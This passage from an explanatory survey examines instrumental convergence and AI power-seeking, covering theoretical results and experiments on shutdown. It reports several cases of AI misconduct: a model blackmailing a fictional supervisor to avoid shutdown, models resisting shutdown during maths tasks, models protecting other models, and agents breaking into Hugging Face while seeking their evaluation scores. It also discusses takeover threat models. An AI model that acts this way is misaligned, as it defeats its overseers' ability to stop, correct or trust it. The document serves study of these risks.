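In the top row, the first branch includes everything the second offers and more. The agent tosses a coin if it prefers red and takes the first branch if it prefers blue. In the middle row, the first branch lets the agent do a little better whatever it wants, so the agent will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Money, energy or computing power might have this effect, though Tarsney concedes that treating them as useful for every end takes "quite a bit of idealization". In the bottom row, neither branch includes the other, but the first contains a copy of the second, as in Turner's theorems. In general, such a copy guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to take the larger branch as the smaller one.

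Survival fits the pattern of the top row. A living agent can do nothing, which would have much the same result as being dead, but it can also act. Gallow would object that Sia might care whether she is alive or dead, whatever happens to the world. Tarsney replies to a similar worry that, if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. So such preferences make individual agents harder to predict but don't clearly reverse the overall tendency.

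### Why power can't always rank the options

Real choices rarely look like the first two rows, because they involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict which of the two a random agent would choose.

His proof compares two kinds of power. The first lets the agent eliminate any single outcome and face equal chances of the rest. The second lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others. For four outcomes, each worth either 0 or 1 to the agent, the expected utilities are as follows.

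| Outcomes the agent values at 1 | Power to eliminate one outcome | Power to favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| one of four | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| two of four | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| three of four | 1 | 5/6 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. These are different kinds of power, and neither is greater for every agent, so predicting which one an agent will seek requires knowing something about its goals. For example, a company's emergency reserve and its research laboratory both give it power, but which it should expand depends on whether it mostly fears ruin or mostly wants a breakthrough.

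### Near-absolute power

The difficulty disappears for an agent with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can both rule out the outcome it considers worst and guarantee the one it considers best, so no agent could do better. No agent will ever have quite that much power, but small changes in an agent's options make only small changes in its expected utility, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

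Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining such power. They will find it tempting unless they can already expect something very good without it, or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. If future AI systems instead live among many rivals, as people do now, seeking power will usually be risky and will rule out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Convergence may then be little help in predicting what they will do.

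He leaves open how often an agent would try for power when the chance of success is limited and the penalty for failure is heavy. A small example shows how much the answer depends on the agent's goals. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent's value for each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent does nothing, it gets the first outcome. If it bids for absolute power, it succeeds with probability p and can choose any of the three, but if it fails, it gets the second.

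The chance that a random agent makes the bid is 1/2 + p/6, which is 0.65 when p is 0.9 and still about 0.52 when p is only 0.1. The chance stays high at low p because a random agent is as likely as not to prefer failure to what it already has, so random goals are a poor guide to risky bids. If we add the premise that the agent would rather keep what it has than fail, the chance becomes p/3, which is 0.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.03 when p is 0.1.

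Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Seeking power disempowers others only where agents want different things and won't give way. He would like a formal account of when that happens.

### Carlsmith's prerequisites

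Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, admitted that some of his earlier work had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". He argues that one has to look at everything an AI system wants and all its options, not just at whether some part of what it wants gives it some incentive to seek power. He uses "going rogue" to mean seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, and sorts the conditions for it into three groups.

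The agency prerequisites concern how the system works. It must be able to make and carry out plans, a plan must be driving its behaviour in the case at hand, and it must stick to that plan long enough to finish. The plans it considers must include one that involves going rogue. The motivation prerequisites are that the system cares at least a little about results in the world, and that it cares about them over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to steal computing power, however much that would help.

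The incentive prerequisites concern whether going rogue is the system's best option overall. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, and would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her choice depends on how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure. He calls these satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion. If S, A, I and F are the corresponding values and p is her chance of success, she does better to steal when

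p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S.

This is Shulman's 2010 comparison of aggression and cooperation, with the value of victory split into what the agent gets and what it has to do to get it. Suppose she values the job at 50, the money at 120, the wrongdoing at −30, and failure at 0.

| What changes | Value of trying to steal | Value of staying honest | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 45 | 50 | stay honest |
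| she likes her job less | 45 | 40 | steal |
| her chance of success rises to 0.6 | 54 | 50 | steal |
| she has no scruples | 60 | 50 | steal |

She wants the money just as much in every row. Carlsmith uses the framework to argue that safety does not have to depend entirely on either giving AI systems perfect motives or making misbehaviour impossible. Societies prevent crime by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to work perfectly.

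Compared with the three properties of an APS system, the 2025 list separates several things that Carlsmith combined or discussed only in passing in 2021.

| Question about the system | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can it gain significant power? | advanced capabilities, part of the definition | affects the chance of success |
| Does it plan? | agentic planning | the ability to plan, and behaviour that a plan drives |
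| Does it finish what it starts? | no separate condition | coherent execution |
| Does it consider seeking power? | strategic awareness, with a doubt about systems that never consider it | consideration of rogue options |
| How far ahead does it care? | discussed, but not part of the definition | adequate time horizon |
| Is seeking power worth it? | depends on capabilities, objectives and circumstances together | satisfaction, ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and the chance of success |

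*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* has nearly the same three groups, along with the assumption that the system judges its chances fairly accurately. A system that misjudged them might attempt a takeover that its own goals give it good reason to avoid.

Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation prerequisites, and expects future ones to meet them, or something close, by default. Companies want systems that can run a week-long project or manage a retirement portfolio. A long time horizon could also appear by accident, such as if a system interprets "harmlessness" as minimising harm into the distant future. He finds it much less clear that these systems' incentives will favour going rogue.

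### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith suggests that earlier writers could neglect the incentives because they had a special case in mind, a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is close to 1, so it needn't worry about failure, and it can probably find a route to power that it has no objection to. The inequality then simplifies to A > S, and even a slight preference for having taken over is enough. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion, that convergence is most predictive near absolute power, as did Bostrom with his singleton.

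Thorstad's bank robber shows where this reasoning could still fail. If an agent objects only to lying or violence, having several ways to take over can let it choose one that avoids them. But someone who thinks it wrong for anybody to rule the world will not change her mind on hearing of a peaceful way to do it, and in Carlsmith's terms her ambition is low however easy the takeover. So even when takeover is easiest, the prediction assumes that the system doesn't much mind humanity losing control, which Thorstad says nobody has established.

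Carlsmith considers it worryingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage, especially if AI capabilities improve very quickly, but he doesn't think it inevitable. By then, somewhat weaker AI systems will have changed the world. People could use them to improve computer security and to watch the new system, and competing projects will have powerful systems of their own.

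That protection could fail if people rely on some AI systems to restrain others, because the systems might join forces, or each might separately stop working for the people it is supposed to serve. Carlsmith uses "global vulnerability" for any situation in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seek it, or because efforts to restrict their options succeed. He expects this broader condition to be much harder to avoid than a single dominant machine. Each system's chance of success would then depend partly on what it expected the other systems to do.

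## From optimal agents to trained ones, 2022 to 2026

The symmetry theorems of 2021 are about optimal policies, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* left extending them to learned, real-world policies for later work. Nobody can compute an optimal policy for a task like running a company, so engineers train a neural network until it does well enough and use the result. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) did part of this work by dropping the premise that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the agent's decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing the procedure's parameters redirects it to other outcomes.

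### Pac-Man, a ghost and two pieces of fruit

Their smallest example uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent that controls him assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order, and picks the outcome with the highest value.

| Value of the ghost | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Direction the agent takes |
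|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Pac-Man goes right under four of the six orders. Swapping the ghost's value with either the cherry's or the apple's turns an order that ranks the ghost first into one that ranks a fruit first. The two orders that rank the ghost first produce four different orders this way, so there must be at least twice as many orders that favour fruit.

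The general theorem has the same form. A parameter setting favours one set of options over another if it makes the agent more likely to choose from that set. If every setting that favours set A over set B has n different rearrangements that favour B, and no two of those settings share a rearrangement, then at least n/(n + 1) of the settings favour B, leaving out ties. Here n is 2 and the share is two thirds. Turner and his earlier co-authors had conjectured that a larger set of options would produce a proportionally stronger tendency, and Turner and Tadepalli proved it.

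### Which decision rules qualify

The count stays the same even if the agent chooses badly. An agent that always picked the outcome it valued least would go left only when the ghost was worth 0, which is again two orders in six. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent chooses better outcomes more often, but not always. With Turner and Tadepalli's settings, it picks the outcome worth 10 about 99.3 per cent of the time, and fruit is more likely than the ghost in the same four orders.

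A satisficing agent picks at random from the outcomes that are good enough. If an outcome must be worth at least 3 to qualify, the agent always chooses fruit in the two orders where the ghost is worth 0. In the other four, the ghost and one piece of fruit both qualify, so the agent has an even chance of dying. The ghost is therefore never more likely than fruit.

All these rules depend only on how much the agent values each outcome. Averaged over the six orders, such a rule chooses each outcome equally often, so it chooses the ghost a third of the time and one of the two fruits two thirds of the time. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule based only on the expected utilities of the options tends to favour the larger set in this way, provided that set contains enough copies of the smaller one. The result doesn't cover a rule that always chooses the ghost, whatever its parameters.

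An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random qualifies, although it has no preferences. It survives two times in three because two of the outcomes are pieces of fruit. The tendency therefore isn't evidence that an agent wants to survive, or that it wants anything.

It also matters that the agent chooses among outcomes. If it tossed a coin to decide between left and right, it would die half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game they use as a larger example, the player begins with five possible actions. If four were fatal, and the agent assigned values to the actions themselves and picked the highest, it would die under four fifths of the rearrangements of those values. The same mathematics would then predict self-destruction. To derive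 a tendency to survive, one has to assume that the agent selects distant outcomes and can find its way to them, which is close to Carlsmith's condition that the agent plans.

### Why training is a further premise

Turner and Tadepalli also treat training as a decision procedure that takes the designers' chosen rewards as parameters and outputs a trained policy. Suppose the designers give a reward for each item the player holds at the end of Montezuma's Revenge. The first room contains a key, and a sword is a few rooms away. DQN, a well-known training algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to produce a policy that leaves the first room, however the rewards are rearranged. A better algorithm might produce a policy that stays for the key or one that leaves for the sword, depending on which item is worth more.

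They speculate that algorithms generally become more retargetable as they improve, because people want methods that can train a system for many tasks. A method that could only produce room cleaners would have limited use. On this view, agents of the time couldn't learn the long sequences of actions that power-seeking requires, so they were not dangerous.

This makes retargetability plausible for good training methods, but applying the theorem to a trained system's goals requires the further premise that changing the rewards correspondingly changes what the system pursues in new situations. Turner had argued in another 2022 essay that this need not happen. In common training methods, reward adjusts the network. The adjustments affect how the network behaves in new situations, but they don't ensure that it will try to earn reward there.

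The agent in the previous section is an example. Its designers trained it to open chests, but it came to collect keys for their own sake. Counting reward functions for chests wouldn't have predicted that behaviour.

Turner and Tadepalli suppose that a capable agent will have internal goals and that different rewards would train different goals into it, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. They compare changing the reward to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change her priorities. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that learned policies tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The thesis leaves open how far trained systems meet that condition.

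### Goals that fit the training

Training at least rules out goals that would have led to different behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind ask how much of the theorems still holds for the goals that remain. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training and that a reward function can represent it, though not necessarily the one the designers used. They call a goal training-compatible if everything the agent does in training is optimal for that goal.

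Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are both compatible goals, because they lead to the same behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent now enters a situation it has never met, where it can either shut down or do something else. If it shuts down, it receives the value of being off once. If it stays on, it can reach at least one state that it can return to again and again. Let S be the value of being off, R the value of each visit to that other state, and V the number of visits, with later visits discounted. Shutting down is then at least as good as returning to that state forever only if

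S ≥ V × R.

If V is greater than 1 and the values are positive, S has to be greater than R. When the two values are swapped, returning forever is worth V × S. This is more than S, and therefore more than R, the new value of being off, so the agent does better to stay on. Swapping the values therefore turns each goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on.

For example, if the agent can stay in the other state at every step and its discount rate is 0.75, V is 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. With S at 10 and R at 2, shutting down is worth 10 and staying on is worth 8. After the swap, shutting down is worth 2 and staying on is worth 40.

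The swap is valid because the agent visited neither state in training, so both goals fit its training equally well. If the agent can reach n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners, and at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is half of them when n is one and nine tenths when n is nine.

### What the shutdown result assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask others to investigate how likely those assumptions are to hold. One is that the agent cares enough about the future. Suppose a state takes five steps to reach and recurs every ten steps. With a discount rate of 0.9, V is just over 1 and the state counts towards n, but with a rate of 0.8, V is about 0.46 and the state doesn't count.

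Another premise is that no state has a negative value. If every state does, an agent has good reason to shut down early. Suppose being off is worth −1 and each visit to the other state is worth −2. With V at 4, shutting down is worth −1 and staying on is worth −8. Swapping the two values changes these totals to −2 and −4, so shutting down is still better.

The model also assumes that being off gives reward only once, whereas in the earlier example with four permanent states, shutdown gave reward at every step. If S and R are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and V is 4, the agent avoids shutdown in seven cases out of eight. If being off gave reward at every step, the agent would avoid shutdown in only half the cases. Neither assumption is obviously correct, because it is unclear how to value the steps after the agent has stopped under a goal about coins or share prices.

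Krakovna and Kramar further assume that the agent cannot get back to any familiar state from the new situation. The argument also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Otherwise, a far-sighted agent that valued one of them highly would have gone there. Its behaviour would have been different, so that goal would not be compatible with the training it actually had.

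Krakovna and Kramar's most important assumption is that training draws the agent's goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. Thorstad objects with an example. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake can walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. She has probably never faced this choice, so on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption we could not use her experience to predict what she will do, and walking away would become less likely with every bad alternative we thought of. But she has learned about theft and cruelty in general, so she will almost certainly walk away.

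Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations. A system that won't help steal a garden snake is unlikely to help steal an albino one, and one that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in a new setting. This seems right, and it undermines n/(n + 1) as an estimate of how often trained systems will resist shutdown, because an agent that recognises features doesn't assign an independent value to every unfamiliar state.

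But the CoinRun agent had also learned a general feature, and it was the wrong one. A system trained by having it finish tasks for people might have learned to do what they ask, or to finish the task, and these goals conflict when someone asks it to stop halfway. Counting states can't show which goal it has learned.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes a different assumption about how training selects goals. If a system already has a broad misaligned goal and expects its supervisors to punish bad behaviour, it will behave well in training. That behaviour will earn high reward, so training will strengthen the goal that led to it. On this account, training would favour power-seeking goals instead of drawing goals at random. But the account assumes the system already has such a goal and understands its supervisors, so the origin of the goal still needs a separate explanation.

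### Training agents not to mind how long they last

Designers can also try to train an agent out of preferring to stay on. Thorstad discusses a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that helps identify the preference they would have to remove. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone will press it, or try to press it. The agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and it will try to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after that.

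Most of Thornley's assumptions are standard ones about consistent preferences and planning ahead. The distinctive one is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change the agent's view of the results, because it is a sign that something may be going badly wrong. An agent that respects people's wishes may also object to ignoring the request. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Defenders of the theorem can answer that an AI system might understand the request and not care, but that is also a premise about its goals.

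Thornley's proposed remedy is an agent with preferences only between histories of the same length. It might prefer collecting three coins in ten steps to collecting two in ten steps, but have no preference between either and any history that lasts twenty steps. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of roughly this kind in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently however long the game lasted, and for not favouring any length. They learned to do both nearly optimally.

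Thorstad complains that being neutral about the length of a game makes the agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or two if it presses a button for a longer one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two. A neutral agent chooses each game half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters. The experiment is limited to very simple agents, but it shows that designers can train an agent not to favour its own survival.

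### Blackmail at a fictional company

Language models are harder to analyse than agents in a grid, but experimenters can change what they tell a model and see whether its behaviour changes. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could read a fictional company's emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

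*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account of these experiments. Anthropic found that models from every major provider it tested were at least sometimes willing to do harmful things, including blackmail and corporate espionage, when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, but said it knew of no such case in real use.

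The model might use blackmail to avoid replacement because the company's plans conflict with a goal it has been given, or it might resist replacement whatever happens to the goal. An experiment can separate these explanations by presenting a goal conflict and a threat of replacement both separately and together.

| Company's plans conflict with the model's goal | Company plans to replace the model | What the model's goal gives it reason to do |
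|---|---|---|
| no | no | carry on as normal |
| yes | no | obstruct the plans |
| no | yes | nothing, if its replacement will serve the goal as well |
| yes | yes | obstruct the plans, and stay on in order to do so |

Instrumental convergence best explains resistance in the last row, where survival is a means to the goal. A model that resisted in the third row would be acting as if it valued its own survival, or perhaps copying characters in stories about AI. That might be just as dangerous, but it would be a different problem, and reassuring the model about its goal wouldn't solve it.

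The blackmail scenario also makes the choice unusually easy for the model to recognise, because the emails contain the threat, the deadline and the means of stopping it. Anthropic pointed out that the danger was imminent, and that one could imagine models acting much earlier against people who were not yet a threat. To do that, a model would need a longer time horizon and would have to find its own opportunities, so blackmail in the prepared scenario isn't strong evidence that a model would act earlier.

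### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, used a much plainer test. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still solved later problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown.

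When the user told the models to comply, the rates fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5. The instruction was less effective on Grok 4.

| What the user told Grok 4 | How often it resisted |
|---|---|
| nothing about allowing shutdown | 88 to 95% |
| allow the shutdown | 72% |
| allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| allow it, as a priority over any other instruction | 2% |

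The Palisade researchers had found in an earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, that clearer instructions reduced resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the instructions explained much of the behaviour. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same test and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

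Thorstad adds that resistance also disappeared in three leading models when the DeepMind researchers explained exactly how to comply with the strengthened instruction. The same happened when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had mainly been trying to survive, this explanation should have made them resist more. The comparison isn't quite clean, because giving a reason also makes it clearer that the user wants the shutdown.

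Google DeepMind's result is good evidence against a strong general desire to survive in these models, but it doesn't rule out instrumental convergence as a cause of their behaviour. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems is treating survival as a means, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot does. Some participants in the online debate called this narrow instrumental convergence, because it depends on one task and ends when the task does. They contrasted it with a general tendency, which a model might acquire through training and carry from one task to the next. The Palisade experiments support the narrow kind, though the models usually allowed the shutdown when clearly instructed to.

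Ambiguity may not explain everything, though. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* calls this surprising. Moving the instruction doesn't change its meaning, so the models must have given it different weight depending on where it appeared. This matters to developers who rely on standing instructions to keep a system safe.

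Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this supports predictions of catastrophe. The test involved a single kind of task in which continuing did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. Both facts limit what one can infer, but even a 2 per cent rate, though low for an experiment, is high for an emergency stop. At that rate, a system that people had to stop a thousand times would resist about twenty times. The figures also describe models from 2025, and later ones may have learned to behave differently.

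A 2026 University of California study found that models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when the scenario told them that other models existed (Fortune, 2026). This kind of resistance is harder to explain as a means to the model's own task. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns of protecting others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either explanation is right, researchers can't infer from resistance to shutdown alone that a model has worked out that survival is useful.

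### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the evaluation would score them, though many were also trying to help other agents. The incident bears on the premises that trained systems will seek access and information as means to a goal, and that knowing an action is out of bounds won't necessarily stop them. It isn't a clean test of either premise, because many of the agents had impossible tasks and received requests from other agents, METR relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.
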